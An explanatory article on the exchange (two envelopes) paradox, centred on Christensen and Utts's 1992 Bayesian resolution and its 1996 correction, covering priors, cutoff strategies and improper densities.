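# Christensen and Utts's Bayesian resolution of the exchange paradox (the two envelopes problem)

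## What is the exchange paradox, and which version did Christensen and Utts address?

The exchange paradox, or two envelopes problem, is a puzzle in probability and decision theory. One envelope holds twice as much money as another, a player picks one of the two at random, and a short calculation seems to show that she should prefer the other. The same reasoning would apply whichever envelope she picked, so it must contain an error. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what the error is. In 1992 the statisticians Ronald Christensen and Jessica Utts published a three-page answer in *The American Statistician*, "Bayesian Resolution of 'the Exchange Paradox'". A Bayesian treats a person's beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Here the beliefs are about how much money the envelopes are likely to hold, and the evidence is the amount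 the player finds.

### The argument for switching

Someone puts a sum M into one envelope and 2M into another that looks identical. A player who does not know M picks one at random, opens it, and finds an amount x. She may keep x or exchange it for the contents of the other envelope.

Suppose x is $100. The argument for switching then runs as follows. Her $100 is either the smaller amount or the larger. If it is the smaller, the other envelope holds $200, and if it is the larger, the other holds $50. She picked at random, so each case has probability 1/2. The expected value of the other envelope, meaning the average of its possible amounts with each weighted by its probability, is therefore

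½ × $200 + ½ × $50 = $125.

Switching looks like a gain of $25 on average. Nothing in the calculation depended on the figure of $100, either. For any x it gives

½ × 2x + ½ × x/2 = 5x/4,

a quarter more than she has. But if she would want to switch whatever she found, she has no need to look, and can switch with the envelope still sealed. She then holds the other envelope, also sealed, and the same argument tells her to switch back. Gill (2021), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, lays the argument out in twelve steps, the last few of which have the player swapping forever, until opening any envelope at all seems more rational than going on.

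But the game is symmetric. The player knows the same things about both envelopes, and each is equally likely to hold the larger sum. The conflict is easiest to see with two players who hold one envelope each, as in Norton's (1998) *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*. Suppose one privately finds $100 and the other $200. By the 5/4 calculation, the first expects to gain $25 from a swap and the second expects to gain $50, but a swap would only move $100 from the second player to the first. Norton states the tension as two claims, that a player has a positive expected gain from swapping whatever amount she finds, and that the procedure for handing out the envelopes gives neither player a systematic advantage.

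It is easy to show that a blind switch is pointless, at least when the averages involved are finite. Gill insists that the problem is instead to say which step of the argument fails. The answer depends on what one thinks the argument was meant to compute.

### Sealed envelopes and a known amount

The argument can be read as an attempt to calculate the other envelope's expected value while both envelopes are still sealed. Gill does this calculation correctly. With probability 1/2 the other envelope holds the larger amount, and its expected value is then twice that of M, the smaller amount. With probability 1/2 it holds the smaller amount, and its expected value is that of M. The average is 3/2 of the expected value of M. The same reasoning gives the same figure for the player's own envelope, so she gains nothing on average by switching.

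In an example from Ackermans (2025), *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, the player knows that the envelopes hold $50 and $100, so each is worth $75 to her before she opens it. The 5/4 calculation fails here because x has to stand for $50 in "2x" and for $100 in "x/2". Schwitzgebel and Dever, in *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, generalize this into a rule that a variable may appear in an expectation formula only if its expected value is the same in every case the formula averages over. The amount in the player's own envelope breaks this rule, since she would expect it to be smaller if she learned that she held the smaller sum.

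Still, the 25 percent figure has some basis. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, a player who switches either doubles her money or halves it, and the average of +100 percent and −50 percent is +25 percent. In dollars, she either gains $50 or loses $50, which averages to zero. A reader of the economist Barry Nalebuff's puzzle column offered this as the whole solution, arguing that there is no contradiction because both players gain on average in percentage terms and neither gains in dollars. In *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, Nalebuff accepted this argument for sealed envelopes but rejected it for opened ones. Once a player has seen $100 in her envelope, an expected gain of 25 percent is an expected gain of $25, and the other player's calculation also gives him an expected gain in dollars.

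That objection leads to the other reading, in which x is fixed and the question is what the other envelope contains given that this one contains x. The two possible amounts, 2x and x/2, are now correct, and x means the same thing throughout, but the probability of 1/2 assigned to each is open to question. Because the player picked at random, she has an even chance of holding the smaller amount whatever M is, but she may not still have an even chance once she knows x. Suppose she knows that whoever filled the envelopes had only $200 to spend on both together. If she finds $100, the other envelope cannot hold $200, so it holds $50, and she is sure to lose by switching. In Gill's terms, the argument mistakes one kind of independence for another. Whether she holds the smaller amount is independent of M, but the argument treats it as independent of x.

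Gill says that philosophers more often take the argument to be about sealed envelopes, while probabilists and statisticians take it to be about a known x. He finds no way to settle which its inventor intended. He adds that the known-x reading does not strictly need an opened envelope, because a player can ask what she would conclude if she found $100, $200, or any other sum.

The statisticians Christensen and Utts addressed the version in which the player sees what her envelope contains before deciding whether to switch. Ackermans lists their paper among these "peeking" versions. Neath and Farrar, who cite the 1992 paper for the solution in *Paradox Problems as a Tool for Understanding Statistical Reasoning*, also have the player open her envelope before she is offered the switch. Explaining why a blind switch gains nothing would therefore not answer Christensen and Utts's question, which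 is whether a player who has found $100 in her envelope should trade it.

### Neckties, cards and envelopes

The Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik described an earlier version of the puzzle, about neckties instead of envelopes, in *Mathematical Recreations*, a book from the early 1940s. Two men each claim to have the finer necktie and ask a third to judge, agreeing that the winner will give his tie to the loser as consolation. Each reasons that he may lose the tie he has but may also win a better one, so the game favors him. Kraitchik then gave a numerical version, in which two people compare the pennies in their purses and whoever has more gives them all to the other.

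His answer was that if neither purse can hold more than some fixed number of pennies, and all combinations are equally probable, each player's possible gains match his possible losses. This is correct, but it does not show where the two players' reasoning goes wrong. Martin Gardner, who retold the game in *Aha! Gotcha*, made the same complaint and admitted that he had found no simple way to explain their mistake.

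A card version appeared in 1953 in *A Mathematician's Miscellany* by the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood, who got the idea from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. An infinite pack contains one card with 0 on one side and 1 on the other, ten cards with 1 and 2, a hundred with 2 and 3, and so on. Someone draws a card at random and holds it up between two players, who see one side each, and the higher number wins. A player who sees a 2 knows that the card is one of the ten marked 1 and 2 or one of the hundred marked 2 and 3, so her chance of having the higher number is one in eleven. The other player works out the same odds for himself, and both would like to change places. Littlewood called the pack a "monstrous hypothesis", and Nalebuff explains that it is monstrous because, before anyone looks, the probability that the number is below any given limit is zero, however high the limit.

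The effect does not depend on doubling. Nalebuff also describes a game in which two people wear consecutive whole numbers on their foreheads. Each sees only the other's number, and the person with the higher number collects that many dollars from the other. A player who sees 43 has either 42 or 44. If she thinks these are equally likely, she could lose $43 or win $44, so the game looks better than fair to her, and by the same reasoning to her opponent.

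The version with envelopes appeared at the end of the 1980s. Sandy Zabell, a statistician whom Gill describes as a subjective Bayesian, wrote about it in 1988 and named this family of puzzles the exchange paradox. According to Gill, Zabell had heard the problem from Steve Budrys of the Odesta corporation, and Nalebuff heard it from the economist Hal Varian, who had heard it from Zabell. Nalebuff set it as a puzzle in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in spring 1988 and devoted a column to readers' solutions the following year. He credits Zabell with the first solution, that a player cannot simply assume that gain and loss are equally likely whatever amount she finds. This objection to the weight of 1/2 was already in print when Christensen and Utts wrote.

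### When a coin fills the second envelope

The game that opens Nalebuff's column differs subtly from the one above. Someone puts a sum of money in an envelope for a player named Ali, then secretly tosses a coin. A second envelope, for a player named Baba, gets twice Ali's amount on heads and half on tails. Both players look in their envelopes, and they trade if both agree.

For Ali the 5/4 calculation is simply right. Say she has $100. The coin fell after that sum was in place and had nothing to do with its size, so Baba really is equally likely to have $200 or $50, and his envelope is worth $125 on average. No belief of Ali's about how much money people tend to put in envelopes can change this. If the game ran a thousand times with $100 in her envelope, she would have $100 each time by keeping it and about $125 a time by switching. (Since a trade needs Baba's consent, she collects that gain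 only if he is willing to trade whatever he finds.)

Baba makes the same calculation as Ali, but only Baba's is wrong. In those thousand games, Ali always has $100, while Baba finds $200 about half the time and $50 the other half. When Baba sees $200, he reasons that Ali is equally likely to have $100 or $400, an average of $250, but he always gets $100 if he trades. Trading therefore loses him $100 when he sees $200 and gains him only $50 when he sees $50, so he loses on average, and Ali gains the same amount.

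The two games differ in what chance decides. In the coin-filled game, Ali's amount is set first and the toss decides whether the other envelope holds double or half of it, so the chances are even for every amount she might find. In the exchange paradox, M is set first and chance decides only which of the two filled envelopes the player gets, so the chances are even for every M. Anyone who infers that they are also even for every amount x the player might find is treating her as though she were Ali, when she may well be in Baba's position. Nalebuff calls the version without the coin the "original" one, and it has since become the standard form of the problem.

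### The probabilities a Bayesian player needs

To judge how likely the other envelope is to hold $200 rather than $50, the player needs beliefs about which sums were likely to be put in the envelopes. Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible values of M before she opens an envelope. If she knows that a coin toss decided whether the envelopes would hold $50 and $100 or $100 and $200, her prior probability is 1/2 for M = $50 and 1/2 for M = $100.

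A *posterior probability* is a prior probability updated on evidence. Under Bayes's rule, the prior probability of each possibility is multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin blindly, tosses it and gets heads. The product is ½ × 1 = ½ for the two-headed coin and ½ × ½ = ¼ for the fair coin. After rescaling, the posterior probability of the two-headed coin is 2/3.

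A prior is *proper* if its probabilities add up to one. This does not require a largest possible amount. A player could give probability 1/2 to M = $1, 1/4 to M = $2, 1/8 to M = $4 and so on without end, and the total would still be one. An *improper* prior is a set of weights used like probabilities although their total is infinite, such as a weight of 1 on each of the amounts $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on. No rescaling can make such weights add up to one. Littlewood's pack of cards has the same defect, with weights of 1, 10, 100 and upward.

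When M can take any value in a range, down to fractions of a cent, the probability of each exact value is zero and the prior is a *density*, a function g whose area over an interval is the probability that M lies in that interval. If g equals 1/100 for every amount from $0 to $100 and zero elsewhere, the probability that M lies between $20 and $30 is 10 × 1/100, or 1/10. Densities can be improper too. Nalebuff points out that no proper density has the same height over all positive amounts, as complete ignorance about M might seem to require, because any height above zero gives an infinite total area and a height of zero gives no area.

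Christensen and Utts's 1992 paper treats the exchange paradox as a problem in Bayesian inference. In Neath and Farrar's account of the Bayesian solution, the smaller amount is an unknown quantity with a prior, and the amount x in the opened envelope is the data. The player decides using the posterior probabilities that the other envelope holds 2x or x/2, so the value of switching depends on the amount seen. Christensen and Utts aimed to show that the paradox does not arise for a player who reasons this way. Part of their treatment was wrong, and they corrected it in 1996 in an exchange with Nelson Blachman. Years later, the statistician David Cox used the paradox in a textbook as a very simple illustration of a wider difficulty in statistical inference. Christensen (2019), in *Statistical Inference*, reviewed that book and answered that he knew to his sorrow that "there is nothing simple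 about the exchange paradox except its statement", citing the 1996 exchange.

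## How does a prior make the value of switching depend on the amount seen?

Suppose the envelopes can hold only certain separate amounts, such as whole numbers of dollars, and a player has found $100. Write p(m) for her prior probability that the smaller amount M equals m. She can have come by her $100 in two ways. Either M is $100 and she picked the smaller amount, or M is $50 and she picked the larger. Because she picked at random, these had probabilities ½ × p(100) and ½ × p(50) before she looked. When Bayes's rule rescales the two, the ½ cancels. For any x, then, the posterior probability that she holds the smaller amount is

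p(x) / (p(x) + p(x/2)).

Neath and Farrar give this formula in their account of the 1992 solution. It is correct for discrete amounts, but a density needs a different formula, which is given in the 1996 correction.

If she holds the smaller amount, switching gains her x, and if she holds the larger, it costs her x/2. The possible gain is twice the possible loss, so switching pays on average as long as the first case is more than half as probable as the second, which means

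p(x) > ½ p(x/2).

Suppose a player's prior for the smaller amount, M, gives $50 a probability of 0.3 and $100 a probability of 0.2. If she finds $100, she has a 2/5 chance of holding the smaller amount. The expected value of the other envelope is 2/5 × $200 + 3/5 × $50 = $110, so she should switch. A second player also gives M = $50 a probability of 0.3, but gives M = $100 a probability of only 0.1. If she finds $100, her chance of holding the smaller amount is 1/4 and the expected value of the other envelope is $87.50, so she should keep what she has. The probabilities the players give to other values of M don't affect either decision once they have seen $100.

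### Ten equally likely amounts

If a prior spreads its probability evenly over a limited set of amounts, the paradox's even chances hold for every amount a player can find except the smallest and largest. Suppose M is equally likely to be $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $512. For a player who finds $64, p(64) = p(32) = 1/10, so the other envelope is equally likely to hold $32 or $128 and is worth $80 on average. The chances are also even for every other amount from $2 to $512. But a player who finds $1 must hold the smaller amount, and one who finds $1,024 must hold the larger.

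| Amount seen | Chance of seeing it | Average gain from switching | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/20 | $1 | +$0.05 |
| $2 to $512 | 1/10 for each amount | a quarter of the amount | +$25.55 in all |
| $1,024 | 1/20 | −$512 | −$25.60 |

A player who always switches therefore gains nothing on average. In 19 games out of 20 she sees an amount at which switching is a good bet, but the loss in the twentieth cancels her average gain from the other 19. If she switches at every amount except $1,024, she avoids that loss and earns an average of $179.05 a game, compared with $153.45 if she always keeps the first envelope.

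The example also explains how two players can each expect to gain from the same swap. Suppose one finds $64 and the other $128, and each knows only her own amount. The first expects to gain $16 and the second $32. Both calculations are correct, but each also counts games with a different pair of amounts. The first includes games where the other envelope holds $32, and the second includes games where it holds $256. Of Norton's two conflicting claims, the false one is that a player expects to gain whatever amount she finds, since a player who finds $1,024 expects to lose.

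If a swap needs both players' consent, they should be even warier. A player with $1,024 will refuse, so a player with $512 could trade only with someone who has $256, and she should refuse too. A player with $256 could then trade only with someone who has $128, so she should also refuse, and so on down to the player with $1, who is willing to trade but has no willing partner.

It may look as though all this depends on there being a largest possible amount. It doesn't. Suppose M is $1 with probability 2/3, $2 with probability 2/9, $4 with probability 2/27, and so on without end, each probability a third of the one before. For any x above $1, p(x) is a third of p(x/2), which is less than the half that switching requires. The chance of holding the smaller amount is 1/4 and the other envelope is worth 7/8 of x. The player should switch at $1 and at no other amount, although no sum is too large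 to turn up. (Other priors with no largest amount, whose probabilities fall more slowly, can favor switching at every x.)

### What a cutoff does

The extra $25.60 in the ten-amount game comes entirely from the pair $512 and $1,024. With any other pair, the player switches whichever envelope she picked, so she still ends up with each amount half the time. With this pair, she switches if she sees $512 and keeps $1,024 if she sees it, so she always finishes with $1,024 instead of an average of $768. That is an average gain of $256 in one game out of ten.

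The same thing happens with any cutoff, where the player switches if she sees that amount or less and keeps her envelope if she sees more. Suppose the smaller amount is M. If the cutoff is below M, she keeps whichever amount she sees, and if it is 2M or more, she trades whichever amount she sees. Either way she averages 3M/2. But if the cutoff is at least M and less than 2M, she trades M and keeps 2M, so she always ends up with 2M. Her average gain is 2M − 3M/2, or M/2.

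So a cutoff never lowers the average for any value of M, and the player needs her prior only to decide where to put it. In the ten-amount game, a cutoff of $64 raises the average by $3.20 and a cutoff of $512 raises it by $25.60. A player with a badly mistaken prior may put her cutoff where it never falls between the two sums, but then her average stays the same. The opposite rule, keeping small amounts and trading large ones, leaves her with the smaller sum whenever the cutoff falls between the two.

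The best rule need not have a single cutoff. If M is either $10 or $30, the player should switch at $10, keep $20, switch at $30 and keep $60. Gill notes that a threshold is typical but that "all kinds of strange things can happen". He does prove that, for any chosen level, the player's chance of holding the smaller amount averages at least 1/2 over the games in which she finds less than that level, and at most 1/2 over the remaining games.

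### Why the chances cannot be even at every amount

In the ten-amount game, the 5/4 calculation was right at nine of the eleven amounts a player could find, but no proper prior makes it right at every amount a player could find. When the possible amounts are separate, this follows from the fact that doubling and halving are equally likely at x only if p(x) = p(x/2). If M might equal a, with probability w, then a player might find 2a, so p(2a) must also be w. The same reasoning applies to 4a, 8a and every further doubling. However small w is, these equal probabilities eventually add up to more than one, which a proper prior does not allow.

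A player can therefore use 1/2 at every x only if her weights sum to infinity, which makes her prior improper. In 1992, Christensen and Utts wrote that the paradox can result from an improper "noninformative" prior and that it reaffirms "the dangers of blindly using such priors" (quoted in *Biased information and the exchange paradox*, 2021).

Gill proves a more general theorem that does not require one amount to be double the other or the amounts to be discrete. If two uncertain quantities are never equal and their joint probabilities stay the same when they are swapped, then the size of the first cannot be independent of whether it is the smaller. For some set of values with positive probability, the first quantity is therefore not equally likely to be the smaller or the larger.

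The proof starts with quantities whose expected values are finite. When the first quantity is the larger, its average is above the second's. By symmetry, the second quantity's average in those cases equals the first quantity's average when the first is the smaller. So the first quantity is larger on average when it is the larger of the two than when it is the smaller. Its size and rank are therefore dependent, which means that its size gives information about its rank. When the expected values are infinite, Gill first applies an increasing function with a bounded range, such as the arctangent, to both quantities. This preserves their order, so the same argument applies.

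Since the theorem assumes only symmetry, it also covers Kraitchik's purses and any similar wager. Gill complains that earlier writers explained these puzzles using one particular prior, which left later readers feeling that nobody had solved the general problem. He credits Samet, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) with a weaker result that does not assume symmetry.

The theorem allows priors that come very close to even chances. If M is equally likely to be any of the first thousand powers of two, instead of the first ten, the 5/4 calculation is right in 999 games out of 1,000. Gill thinks a player who knows almost nothing about M could reasonably have a prior like this, and that one could not then fault her for using 1/2 as an approximation. Always switching still gains her nothing on average, because the enormous loss from switching away from the largest possible amount cancels the gains from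 switching at all the other amounts. But she is unlikely ever to see that loss. The expected value of M is so large that M falls below it 991 times in 1,000. Gill proves that, for any sequence of priors that approaches even chances, M becomes almost certain to be less than any given fraction of its expected value. He concludes that expected values are then a poor guide to action.

### Playing without a prior

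A player may reply that she has no idea how much money people put in envelopes, or that M is a fixed sum and probabilities do not apply to it. The second reply is natural for a frequentist, who takes probabilities to be long-run frequencies in a repeatable process. *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum* (2026) develops it at length. The paper treats the two sums as fixed but unknown, gets the same averages as the sealed-envelope calculation, and concludes that a rational player is indifferent between keeping and switching.

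This is sound for a player who has not looked. The paper holds that opening the envelope makes no difference to its main argument, which is harder to accept because the cutoff calculation above also treats M as fixed. If M is $64, a player who ignores the amount she finds averages $96, whether she always keeps or always switches. A player who switches when she finds $100 or less, and otherwise keeps, gets $128 every time. She doesn't need a probability for M to do this, though she is lucky that her cutoff falls between the two amounts.

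She doesn't need that luck if she chooses the cutoff at random. The idea comes from a puzzle that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1987. In Gill's account, one player writes two different numbers on slips of paper, and a second player picks a slip at random, looks at it and has to say whether it is the larger. The second player can do better than the one-half chance he would get by guessing, though Cover wrote that this "seems absurd." He draws a random number of his own, by a method that gives every interval some chance of containing it, and answers as though this were the number on the other slip. He is certain to be right if his number falls between the two written numbers and is right half the time if it falls outside them, so his overall chance is above one half whatever the first player wrote.

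With envelopes, the random number serves as the cutoff, and the average gain is M/2 times the chance that it lands between M and 2M. Suppose the player draws it so that its chance of being below any amount z is z/(z + $100). If M is $100, the cutoff lands between $100 and $200 one time in six, so her average rises from $150 to about $158.33. If M is $1, she gains about half a cent. If M is $10,000, she gains about $25 on an average of $15,000. The gain is always positive, but it is sizable only if the cutoff tends to land near the sums in the envelopes. She needs some idea of M to draw the cutoff that way, although the guarantee of some gain does not depend on her beliefs about M.

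A frequentist can also accept probabilities for M if they describe a real process. If an organizer runs the game many times and draws M from the same distribution each time, that distribution serves as the prior, and Gill points out that the mathematics is then identical to the Bayesian's. Cho and Lim (2021) take this approach in *A frequentist’s resolution of the exchange paradox*. Their strategy maximizes the expected gain given the amount seen and is the same as the Bayesian one. They attribute the paradox to an extra assumption of symmetry that players make by mistake, and they show that no distribution of the money satisfies it.

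### Evidence taken for probability

Cho and Lim say their diagnosis is equivalent to one that the statistician Yudi Pawitan gave in 2001 in terms of likelihood. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of what the player observed if that hypothesis is true. The chance that she picks the $100 is 1/2 whether the envelopes hold $50 and $100 or $100 and $200, so her observation supports the two hypotheses equally. But the probability of each hypothesis also depends on how probable it was before she looked, so it need not be 1/2.

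Neath and Farrar argue that this slip is what makes the 5/4 calculation so tempting, since the calculation averages the two possible amounts using likelihoods when it should use posterior probabilities. They connect it with a common misreading of p-values, in which a researcher mistakes a measure of the evidence in the data for a measure of how strongly to believe a hypothesis. *The two envelopes paradox in non-Bayesian and Bayesian statistics* (2014) identifies the same error, and rejects the phrase "with probability 1/2" although both pairs of amounts have equal likelihood.

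The slip is easy to miss because the two likelihoods in the envelope game happen to add up to one, as probabilities would. With the two coins in the drawer, the likelihoods of heads were 1 and 1/2, which add up to 3/2, so they could not be the probabilities of the two coins. If a player's prior gives M = $50 and M = $100 the same probability, her posterior probabilities after seeing $100 equal the likelihoods, and the 5/4 calculation is correct for that amount.

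## What was the error, and what did the 1996 correction change?

Over the next four years, *The American Statistician* printed four letters about Christensen and Utts's paper. D. A. Binder and T. Ridgway each wrote one in 1993, and S. M. Ross wrote one in 1994. Christensen's list of publications includes a reply, written with Utts, to each of these three. Nelson Blachman's letter, which led to the correction, appeared in 1996 (volume 50, pages 98–99) with a response from Christensen and Utts.

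The physicist Vázquez (2012), in *The two envelopes probability paradox*, describes a mistake in several earlier works, the 1992 paper among them. According to Vázquez, these works found that a player whose prior for M is a density proportional to 1/x should be indifferent between keeping and switching. That result follows from taking the rule for separate amounts, p(x)/(p(x) + p(x/2)), and putting a density g in place of p. For this density g(x/2) is twice g(x), so the chance of holding the smaller amount comes out as 1/3, and the other envelope is worth

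1/3 × 2x + 2/3 × x/2 = x.

But with a density, the second term needs a factor of 1/2, which raises the chance to 1/2 and the value of the other envelope to 5x/4. Vázquez cites the 1992 paper but not the 1996 letter, so this diagnosis is separate from Blachman's. Both very likely identify the same error, since the missing factor is the only difference between the Bayesian calculations for discrete amounts and for a density.

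### Why doubling halves a density

Suppose M can be any positive amount, including fractions of a cent, and a player finds $200 to the nearest dollar. If she holds the smaller amount, M lies between $199.50 and $200.50. That interval is a dollar wide, so its probability is about g(200). If she holds the larger amount, M lies between $99.75 and $100.25. That interval is only 50 cents wide, so its probability is about g(100)/2. Doubling M spreads that same probability over a full dollar, which halves the density.

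The 1/2 for her random pick cancels as before, and finer rounding leaves the ratio of the two probabilities the same. For any x, then, the chance that she holds the smaller amount is

g(x) / (g(x) + ½ g(x/2)).

Switching still pays when this case is more than half as probable as the other, but with the extra factor the condition becomes

g(x) > ¼ g(x/2).

Without the factor, the quarter would be a half. *The Two-envelope Problem* (2015) reaches the same condition by calculating the expected gain directly.

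One can check the factor by adding up the probabilities of all the amounts x the player might see, which must total one. With the halving, the density of x is ½ g(x) + ¼ g(x/2), and each term has an area of ½, so the total is one. Without the halving, the second term is ½ g(x/2), which has an area of one, so the total is 3/2. Vázquez admits that the ¼ is surprising at first.

An example in whole cents shows why the rule for separate amounts fails here, even though real money comes in cents and a cent is very small. Suppose M is equally likely to be any whole number of cents up to $1,000. A player who finds $400.00 may have the smaller amount or twice $200.00, and the chances are even, as the rule for separate amounts implies. A player who finds $400.01 must hold the smaller amount, because an odd number of cents can't be twice a whole number of cents. A player can find one of these two sums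 in three equally likely ways, and in two of them she holds the smaller amount. If she ignores the last digit, her chance of holding the smaller amount is therefore 2/3, as the density rule gives for a flat density.

So both rules are right, but the rule for separate amounts assumes that the player can use the last digit as a clue. The philosopher David Chalmers excludes such clues in *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (1994) by stipulating that the envelopes can hold any positive real number. He regards the division of money into cents as an inessential distraction.

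### What the mistake costs a player

Suppose a player's prior for M is an exponential density with a mean of $100,

g(m) = (1/100) e^(−m/100),

which is highest near zero and falls by half about every $69. The ratio of g(x) to g(x/2) is then e^(−x/200). Switching pays while this ratio is above 1/4, which means up to a cutoff of 200 × ln 4, or $277.26. With the uncorrected rule the ratio has to be above 1/2, and the cutoff is 200 × ln 2, or $138.63.

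| Amount seen | Chance of holding the smaller amount | Value of the other envelope | Chance by the uncorrected rule | Value by the uncorrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 55% | $132 | 38% | $107 |
| $200 | 42% | $227 | 27% | $181 |
| $300 | 31% | $289 | 18% | $232 |

At $100 and $300 the two rules lead to the same decision, though they give different values for the gain or loss from switching. At $200 they lead to opposite decisions. The other envelope is worth about $227, so the player should switch, but by the uncorrected rule it is worth only $181 and she would keep what she has.

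Vázquez works through the exponential case in general form. The expected value of the other envelope is nearly 3x/2 when x is very small and little more than x/2 when x is very large. For very small x, the uncorrected rule gives about 5x/4 because it puts the player's chance of holding the smaller amount at about 1/2, as in the paradox, when the correct chance is close to 2/3.

Her average winnings follow from the earlier result that a cutoff adds M/2 to her average whenever the cutoff is at least M and less than 2M. She averages $150 a game if she never switches, $162.50 with the uncorrected cutoff, and $168.04 with the right one. The mistake costs her about $5.54 a game, nearly a third of what she could gain by looking. It affects her winnings only when x falls between the two cutoffs, which happens in 7 games out of 32. In those games, keeping her envelope costs her an average of about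 $25.

Leaving out the halving overstates the probability that the player holds the larger amount. She may therefore keep an envelope she should trade, but she will never trade one she should keep.

### Which prior makes the chances even

The 5/4 calculation is right at every x only if the two terms in the density rule are always equal. This requires g(x) to be half of g(x/2), so the density must halve each time the amount doubles. A density proportional to 1/x does this, whereas a flat density makes the chance of holding the smaller amount 2/3.

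The density 1/x is the continuous counterpart of equal weights on all the powers of two. It gives the interval from $1 to $2 the same weight as the interval from $2 to $4, from $4 to $8, and so on. Because there are infinitely many such intervals, the total weight is infinite, as it must be for any prior that keeps the chances even at every amount. Multiplying 1/x by a function that always has the same value at x and 2x also keeps the chances even.

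Vázquez works out the value of the other envelope for three improper densities. The last column below gives the results without the halving.

| Density proportional to | Chance of holding the smaller amount | Value of the other envelope | Value by the uncorrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 2/3 | 3x/2 | 5x/4 |
| 1/x | 1/2 | 5x/4 | x |
| 1/x² | 1/3 | x | 4x/5 |

The first two entries in the last column are correct values, but for the wrong densities, because leaving out the halving has the same effect as dividing the density by the amount. This turns a flat density into 1/x and 1/x into 1/x². The prior that actually leaves a player indifferent at every x is 1/x², and Vázquez can think of no physical argument for adopting it.

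The density 1/x, which statisticians call a Jeffreys prior, keeps the same form when the unit of money changes. Vázquez considers it the natural choice here because nothing in the problem indicates whether the sums are pennies or millions. A flat density expresses such ignorance poorly because it makes M a hundred times as likely to lie between $100 and $200 as between $1 and $2, and a player who knows nothing about M has no reason to believe that.

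The density rule depends only on the ratio of g(x) to g(x/2), so multiplying g by a constant changes nothing. The formula returns a sensible-looking probability even when the total weight is infinite, which makes it easy to use an improper prior without noticing. *The Two-envelope Problem* lists the function 2^(−4x²) among its improper distributions. But the area under that function, unlike the area under 1/x, is finite, so multiplying by the right constant makes it a proper density, with an ordinary cutoff at about 0.82.

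### Why an improper prior has no overall average

A 25 percent gain from switching at every x does not imply an average gain before the player looks. One can see why by starting with a proper prior that has a largest amount and then raising that amount, as Vázquez does.

Suppose the smaller amount, M, is equally likely to be anything up to $1,000, and call the amount the player finds x. If x is less than $1,000, she has a 2/3 chance of holding the smaller amount, and the other envelope is worth 3x/2 on average. If x is more than $1,000, she must hold the larger amount, and the other envelope is worth x/2. (Vázquez prints x/4 for this case, but only x/2 makes the averages balance.) If she always switches, the amounts below $1,000 contribute a gain of $187.50 per game, averaged over all games, and the amounts above $1,000 contribute an equal loss. Raising the limit on M does not make the losses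 less likely, because she finds more than the limit in a quarter of all games, whatever the limit is.

With a density proportional to 1/x between $1 and $100, the other envelope is worth 2x on average if the player finds less than $2, 5x/4 if she finds between $2 and $100, and x/2 if she finds more than $100. Vázquez simulated a million games with this prior, and the averages matched these values. The player finds more than $100 in only about one game in 13, but switching then loses about $72 on average, which cancels her gains in the other games. With this prior, a wider range of amounts makes the losing region less likely, but the losses in it grow enough to still cancel the gains.

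Without a limit, the losing region disappears. Switching looks good at every amount x, so nothing balances the gains. But the prior is now improper, so it gives no probabilities for averaging over all games.

Adding up the gains and losses anyway gives no definite answer, because the series has no sum. If M = $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on each get a weight of 1, then for each M a player who always switches gains M if she picked the smaller amount and loses M if she picked the larger. Grouping these terms by the value of M gives a total of zero, since each gain cancels a loss. Grouping them by the amount she sees gives +1 for $1, −1 + 2 for $2, −2 + 4 for $4 and so on, all positive, with a sum that grows without limit. Grouping them by the amount in the other envelope gives a sum that falls without limit. Norton illustrates the difficulty with the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which also has no sum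 but seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on where one puts the brackets.

Statisticians often use improper priors without trouble, and Vázquez defends the practice. The recommended method is to start with a proper prior, finish the calculation, and only then remove the prior's limits, accepting the result if it is sensible. By this test, a player with a 1/x prior can accept the posterior probability of 1/2 at a given x, but she cannot then conclude that she gains by switching before she looks. This is compatible with Christensen and Utts's 1992 warning against using such priors "blindly".

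### The slip after 1996

In 2019, Neath and Farrar repeated the mistake, giving the uncorrected formula without limiting it to separate amounts. They added that the two chances are equal if and only if the prior is an improper uniform distribution. Equal weights on all the powers of two do make the chances equal, but a flat density does not. The "only if" is too strong even for separate amounts, because a prior could give weight 1 to every power of two and weight 5 to three times every power of two, and the chances would still be equal at every amount.

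Vázquez found the flat density paired with the 5/4 result in *Lost Causes in and beyond Physics*, a 2007 book by the mathematical physicist R. F. Streater. Streater also treated the difficulties with improper priors as evidence against the Bayesian view of probability. Vázquez replies that the fault is in the problem, which is not well defined for a player who has no idea how large the sums might be.

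A flat density and even chances are easy to pair because both look like the absence of information. Vázquez suggests that people also swap one game for another without noticing. In the substitute game, the player picks one of two hidden sums on a computer. The computer then resets her sum to $10 and the other to $20 if it was the larger or $5 if it was the smaller. The $10 carries no information about the original sums, so the player is in the same position as Ali in the coin-filled game, and the other option has an expected value of $12.50. A player who thinks "call whatever I have $10" is reasoning about this game rather than the exchange paradox, in which she sees the real amount.

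### What is left of the 1992 argument

The correction leaves most of Christensen and Utts's reasoning unchanged. The value of switching still depends on the amount seen, x. The rule for discrete amounts stays the same, and an improper prior can still give an expected value of 5x/4 from switching for every x.

The missing factor also affects whether a proper prior is enough to prevent the paradox. Suppose a player's prior has density g and switching pays at every amount x. Under the uncorrected rule, g(x) would always be more than half of g(x/2). The interval from $2 to $4 is twice as wide as the interval from $1 to $2, so it would have a greater probability. The interval from $4 to $8 would have a greater probability still, and so on without end, so the total probability would be infinite. A player who trusted the uncorrected rule could therefore conclude that, with any proper density, switching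 does not pay at some amounts.

With the corrected rule, g(x) only has to be more than a quarter of g(x/2). Each interval then needs just over half the probability of the one before, and probabilities that shrink this way can add up to one.

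## Can a proper prior still favour switching whatever one sees?

A proper prior can still favour switching whatever one sees. The philosopher and economist John Broome gave an example in 1995 in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, and he called such priors "paradoxical". He wanted to show that the paradox can arise even for a Bayesian with a prior for the sums in the envelopes, contrary to what others had suggested.

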